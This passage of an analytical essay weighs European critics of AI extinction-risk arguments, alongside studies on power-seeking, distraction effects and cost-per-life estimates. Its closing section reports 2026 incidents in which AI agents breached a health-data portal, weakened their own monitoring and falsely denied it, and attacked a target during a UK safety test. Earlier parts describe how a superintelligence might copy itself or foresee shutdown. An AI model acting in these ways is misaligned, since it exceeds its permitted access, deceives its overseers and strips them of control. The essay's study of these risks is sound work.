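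Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Being switched off leaves only one option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad adds to their model a place he calls Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it has a huge number of options, all harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to go there. If so, people could make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If the AI would see through the trick, counting its options is a poor way to predict its behavior. Thorstad also argues that training does not pick an agent's values at random. He has many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this does not make him likely to harm her.

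The Dreamland example is a strong objection to the theorem. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a system that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. The Claude model that created fake accounts in the British test of July 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong. But its behaviour was closer to robbing a bank than to taking over the world, so Thorstad could accept the example. He claims only that the leading arguments fail, not that the risk is low. People could also lose control to a dictator armed with AI, or by handing over one task after another, even if no AI system sought power.

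If Thorstad persuades a reader to lower the probability that such systems will seek power from 65% to 1%, Carlsmith's total falls from 5% to about 0.08%. Assuming that $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk and that only living people count, spending it on AI safety would save 17 times as many lives as bednets at the higher risk, but bednets would save nearly four times as many as AI safety at the lower one. For someone who counts 10²⁴ future lives, bednets would save more only if the risk fell below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no argument about how machines choose their goals could justify that much confidence. A strong longtermist who trusts the calculation therefore has almost no reason to care whether Thorstad is right about AI.

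## Did the critics reject the danger or only the argument for it?

For anyone who does not count 10²⁴ future lives, the case for worrying about AI extinction risk depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is. So it matters whether the European critics dispute the danger or only the longtermists' reason for caring about it. Most of them never say directly which they dispute. They were writing about ethics, ideology or the super-rich, so readers have to infer their view of the danger from a sentence or two.

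### Where the critics stand

The table sorts critics by what they wrote about AI as a threat to all of humanity. It includes Crary, who is American, because European critics cite her so often.

| Position on the danger | Critic | View in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it | Landgrebe and Smith | Machines will never rule the world |
| | Fuchs | Warnings of a machine takeover are "undoubtedly nonsensical" |
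| | Alombert | The coming superintelligence is a "mythology" |
| | Ganascia | The singularity is a myth |
| Call it exaggerated or unproven | Julian Müller | Longtermists may have "puffed up" superintelligence |
| | Nosthoff and Maschewski | The warnings of 2023 built a myth around AI's powers |
| | Fritz | Such warnings can be "criti-hype" |
| | Diéguez | The forecasts look like marketing, though some of the fear is sincere |
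| | Crary | Language models probably cannot become agents |
| Leave it open | Stöcker | Longtermism may excuse the rich from facing present dangers |
| | Ostermayer | Longtermism spares people their fear of the climate crisis |
| | Wenzlhuemer | Nobody can trace the effects of an action over millennia |
| | Sadin | People are losing their say in their own affairs |
| Accept it on other grounds | Dupuy | AI lies on a road that may end in extinction |
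| | Riedener | The United States should spend more on AI safety |
| | Brette | A system without a mind or ill will could still harm people |
| | Schliesser | Effective altruists may have helped to rush humanity towards extinction |

Only four of the seventeen entries deny the danger, and two of those, Alombert and Ganascia, reject just the idea of a thinking machine that surpasses people. Brette could almost have gone in another row, because he accepts the mechanism that AI researchers fear but thinks multinational companies are a better example of it. Jonas is missing because he wrote too early to have a view on superintelligence.

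A critic's philosophical tradition does not predict whether they reject the danger or only the argument for it. Fuchs and Riedener both ask what human life is like from the inside, but Fuchs calls the fear nonsense, while Riedener wants a bigger budget for AI safety.

### Torres in 2022 and in 2026

Torres does not fit into one category. In 2022 Torres warned in the Washington Post that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Tangermann reported the essay for the technology site Futurism under the headline *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, which changed "possible" to "likely". By 2025 Torres was sceptical of people who expect AI to kill everyone, but still wanted precautions against any catastrophe that could do so.

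In the autumn of 2026, Torres added a different warning in *The Media Is Failing Us*. AI companies say that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one with the wrong goals, could kill everybody. Torres (2026) answers that a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end the species too.

1. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for any event that would prevent a posthuman civilisation from spreading through the universe.
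2. The founders of AI safety research defined "alignment" as ensuring that a superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe.
3. So an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman civilisation.
4. In that civilisation, digital beings would take the place of *Homo sapiens*.
5. So our species would disappear even if the researchers succeeded.

For this reason, Torres (2026) calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist" in *AI Safety, Explained*. The third step is faulty. A superintelligence that cured diseases and otherwise left people alone would neither rule out a posthuman future nor bring one about. Many people who work on AI safety today also use "alignment" to mean something much more modest, such as getting a system to do what its developers intended.

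The argument does apply to some people, though. Torres quotes an open letter from October 2026 in which the American blogger Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI for good would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Someone who believes that wants such an AI built eventually, however careful they are about the timing.

Torres's own ethics makes the charge harder to state. If it is not inherently bad for humanity to die out peacefully and by choice, neither is it inherently bad for people to freely choose to become something else. The objection therefore has to be that people would not choose it. Torres (2026) makes that claim in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writing that practically all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want a superintelligence to take over, and that those who do have not thought about how the handover would go. No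 one has surveyed the whole world, so the figure is rhetorical, but it is hard to imagine a peaceful transfer of all power to machines that most people oppose.

In 2023, European journalists quoted Torres for the view that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. That view alone is now an incomplete account of Torres's position, because Torres considers the attempt to build superintelligence a grave danger, whether or not its makers can control the machine.

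### AlgorithmWatch takes the risk without the theory

The plainest European statement that one can worry about AI's long-term risks and still reject longtermism comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes both present and long-term risks seriously. They agree that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they consider the rest of longtermist theory unnecessary for that purpose.

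Loi and colleagues complain in part that people in this debate treat superintelligence as inevitable, so they stop asking whether anybody should build it and argue only about how to align it. This is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, who declared in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. But in a note, Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, based on an article whose title includes the words "shut it all down". That label doesn't fit him, because he would not call for a shutdown if he thought superintelligence was unstoppable.

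Like Masrani, they object to false precision, because longtermists multiply surveyed opinions by an almost infinite number of future people. They write that even a 1% chance of extinction then outweighs anything that affects only the present. But their example undermines the complaint, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths, which would be reason enough for a government to act without considering future generations.

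Loi and colleagues also object to the choice of which dangers get studied. Human rights violations can weaken a democracy, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to deal with a threat to everyone. They think this chain of events is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit the idea still needs research. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a good reason to defend courts and elections.

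Companies can also discuss extinction at no cost because, as with Dupuy's shareholders, it would leave nobody to care about the loss, whereas a rule against discriminatory software would cost them money at once. That seems right to me, and it is also an argument for regulating the extinction risk by law, since companies have no financial reason to prevent it.

Loi and colleagues conclude that dialogue will remain impossible while longtermists give overwhelming weight to unlikely extinctions. This may be true of a strong longtermist who trusts the calculation, but not of someone who puts the risk at a few per cent and cares about people alive today.

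AlgorithmWatch's alternative to longtermism is mostly a programme for addressing present harms. It develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, tests what chatbots tell voters in German and Swiss elections, and looks into data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. It also promises "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but doesn't say what they would be. The paper's closing claim that what is at stake is "not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence" is odd given its earlier promise to take long-term risks seriously.

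### Three popular arguments for looking elsewhere

To dismiss the danger, a critic needs an argument about the danger itself. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that sceptics had made such arguments mostly in interviews and blog posts and rarely in academic journals. The seven authors work in Leuven, Brussels, Poznań and Utrecht, and Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper reconstructs three of these arguments premise by premise, without claiming that any one critic holds all the premises, and uses "existential risk" to mean extinction.

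The distraction argument, in their version, goes like this:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, it helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it does all this, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
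3. So talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talking about extinction exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. AI executives are prominent in the debate, as executives are in every industry's politics, though tobacco and energy companies usually played their risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which suggests that politicians have not been distracted. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data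 does little to prevent an AI takeover.

Some of their evidence is thin. They mention a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety concerns, and infer that the company was suppressing discussion of all harms instead of steering it towards the future, though it could have done both. The Californian example has held up better than they could have known. In September 2025 Newsom did sign a law on catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed one on companion chatbots, so the first law evidently did not distract the state from other harms.

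Europe's experience supports the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act regulates both software that ranks job applicants and "systemic" risks from the most capable models. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, it cited missing technical standards and the burden on business, not the risk of extinction.

The second argument is the one from human frailty:

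1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by curbing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to curb them anyway.
4. If curbing them would reduce the threat and is worth doing anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence and takeover.
5. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

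Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because researchers who work separately and sensibly might produce results that become dangerous only when someone combines them. A defender can reply that combining them carelessly is also a human failing, but if every possible accident counts as a failing, the premise is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI from it. They also find the fourth premise unsupported, because one may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI scientists, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, and that this is not a good moment to rely on human judgement.

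The last argument is about checkpoints:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several things had happened.
2. People would have to build it, give up control over the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get at weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
3. At each of these points, people can step in.
4. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

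Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to other computers and foresee attempts to shut it down. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

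Their reply about the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. Such a machine could of course outwit people, but the definition gives critics who doubt that any machine will be like that no reason to change their minds. On the earlier checkpoint, Pinker and the people he mocks agree more than either side admits, since Pinker's advice, "don't build one", is also what Yudkowsky wants.

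None of the three arguments mentions utilitarianism or future people, and finding them weak does not show that the danger is large.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument includes a testable claim about human attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

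The experiments assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

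The headlines about extinction made people take that danger more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen, but ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They also rose by 0.12 in the third, though that increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

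One result in the second experiment favored the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated that impact 0.11 points higher. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

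The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which readers frightened by superintelligence stop caring about biased software, but they don't settle much else. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and rated the two worries on separate scales, so they could give both a high score. A minister with one vacancy to fill, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, therefore counts the result as evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The participants were also all American or British. Germans and French people, whose newspapers started the European dispute, might react differently, though it isn't obvious why they would.

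### Counting only the living

The case for working on AI safety can be made by counting only people alive today. If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, it saves an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each.

Bednets still save lives more cheaply than AI safety does, but few governments decide what to fund on that basis. They spend far more per life to protect their own citizens, and by that standard AI safety looks cheap even when only those citizens are counted.

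| Lives counted | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive (8 billion) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| The European Union (450 million) | 4,500 | $222,000 |
| Germany (83 million) | 830 | $1.2 million |

A European Commission handbook on transport puts the cost to society of one road death at about €3.3 million, a little under $4 million. By that measure, Germany could pay the whole billion alone and still gain more than it spent. For the European Union as a whole, the spending would be worthwhile unless the guess about what it achieves were more than about seventeen times too high.

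This does not make the guess any better. A critic who refuses to add up small chances will reject these figures too, but must also reject how European states decide where to put crash barriers. A critic who objects only to counting people not yet born has no reason to reject the table.

Some of the people most worried about AI already argue this way. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They say that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, that building one would be lethal, and that aggressive enough policy could still prevent the catastrophe. None of these points depends on how many people might live later. The case rests on its claims about machines, and Bensinger and colleagues are extremely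 confident in them. They expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

### European philosophers who argue about the machines

A few philosophers on the continent have taken up those claims directly. The German philosopher Leonard Dung defends the most alarming conclusion, in "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI" (2024):

1. It is practically possible to build AI by 2100 that could take power from humanity.
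2. If it is possible, competition and poor coordination will ensure that somebody builds it.
3. Giving AI the goals its designers intend is hard, and many developers will try, so some powerful systems will have the wrong goals.
4. Power over humanity is useful for a wide range of wrong goals, so such systems will try to take it.
5. So humanity will permanently lose its power by 2100, and may die out.

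Dung's argument does not depend on adding up future happiness. Each of its four premises is open to doubt. A reader who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with a 24% chance that all four are true, which is still almost five times the surveyed researchers' 5%. The fourth premise is the most open to challenge because it is close to the claim about power-seeking that Thorstad attacks.

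Vincent Müller, who teaches in Erlangen, and Michael Cannon think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2022), they point out that the argument depends on a machine having enough general intelligence to escape human control, and also on the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, even an absurd one such as making as many paper clips as possible. That claim is plausible if intelligence is skill at finding means to an end. But a machine with general intelligence, like a person's, could ask whether paper clips are worth making.

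The ambiguity is real, but I doubt that it makes anybody safer. To escape control, a system would have to beat people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could do so without ever questioning its aims. It might also question them and keep them, as many thoughtful criminals do. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reject one argument for the danger, but they accept that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

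"The selfish machine?" (2024), by Maarten Boudry of Ghent and Simon Friederich of Groningen, similarly disputes the American researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among competing AI systems would favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that wolves evolved without anyone's guidance, but people bred dogs to be docile, and AI developers likewise keep the systems that suit them. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI which "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

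The comparison with dogs is reassuring only as far as breeders can see which traits they are selecting. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing its tasks may get an obedient agent, but may also get one that finishes a task when it should have stopped.

Friederich rejects one popular reason for fearing AI, but he has also argued that obedient AI would be dangerous. In "Symbiosis, not alignment" (2023), he warns that a very powerful system which always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them enormous power, and that someone would eventually abuse it, possibly causing extinction or permanent dystopia. If liberal democracies allow AI this powerful at all, he wants it to develop over generations as a shared social project.

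In 2021, Thomas Metzinger of Mainz called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious AI or knowingly risks doing so, because engineers might otherwise, without noticing, create machines that suffer on a huge scale. Longtermists, by contrast, assume that most digital minds would be happy. In a 2017 thought experiment, which he did not offer as a forecast, Metzinger imagined a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that knows more about suffering than we do. It concludes that we would be better off not existing, and that only a deep-seated attachment to life stops us from seeing this. The story shows that giving a machine good values is a less complete solution than it sounds, since people disagree about which values are good.

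### Agents that misbehaved in 2026

Most of these arguments predate any real case of an AI agent working against people it had no right to harm. There are now many such cases. Fortune reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

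ABC News reported two further cases in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026). Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The British test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 is the most instructive case because the testers repeated it. In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the testers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. So Thorstad's reassuring conversation with GPT-4o is poor evidence of how a model will act. Newer Claude models attacked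 less, but they also said more often that someone was testing them, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

These cases weaken the reply that loss of control is science fiction. They are a particular problem for anyone who relies on people noticing trouble in time, because Australia's government did not hear of the breach for about three months.

These incidents do not show that extinction is likely. The British institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on, and it says that no harm resulted. None of the agents is known to have sought power over humanity, and people eventually found out what the agents had done. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world where AI will kill everyone as in one where it won't, should raise their estimate to about 2%. That is a large change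 for a government that counts its own citizens, and the incidents should not reassure anyone who already put the risk at 10%.

They also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. An agent that enters a health database without permission violates people's privacy, which is the kind of problem AlgorithmWatch raises, and has also escaped its operators' control, which is the kind Dung raises. A law requiring OpenAI to tell the Australian government within days would have helped with both problems.
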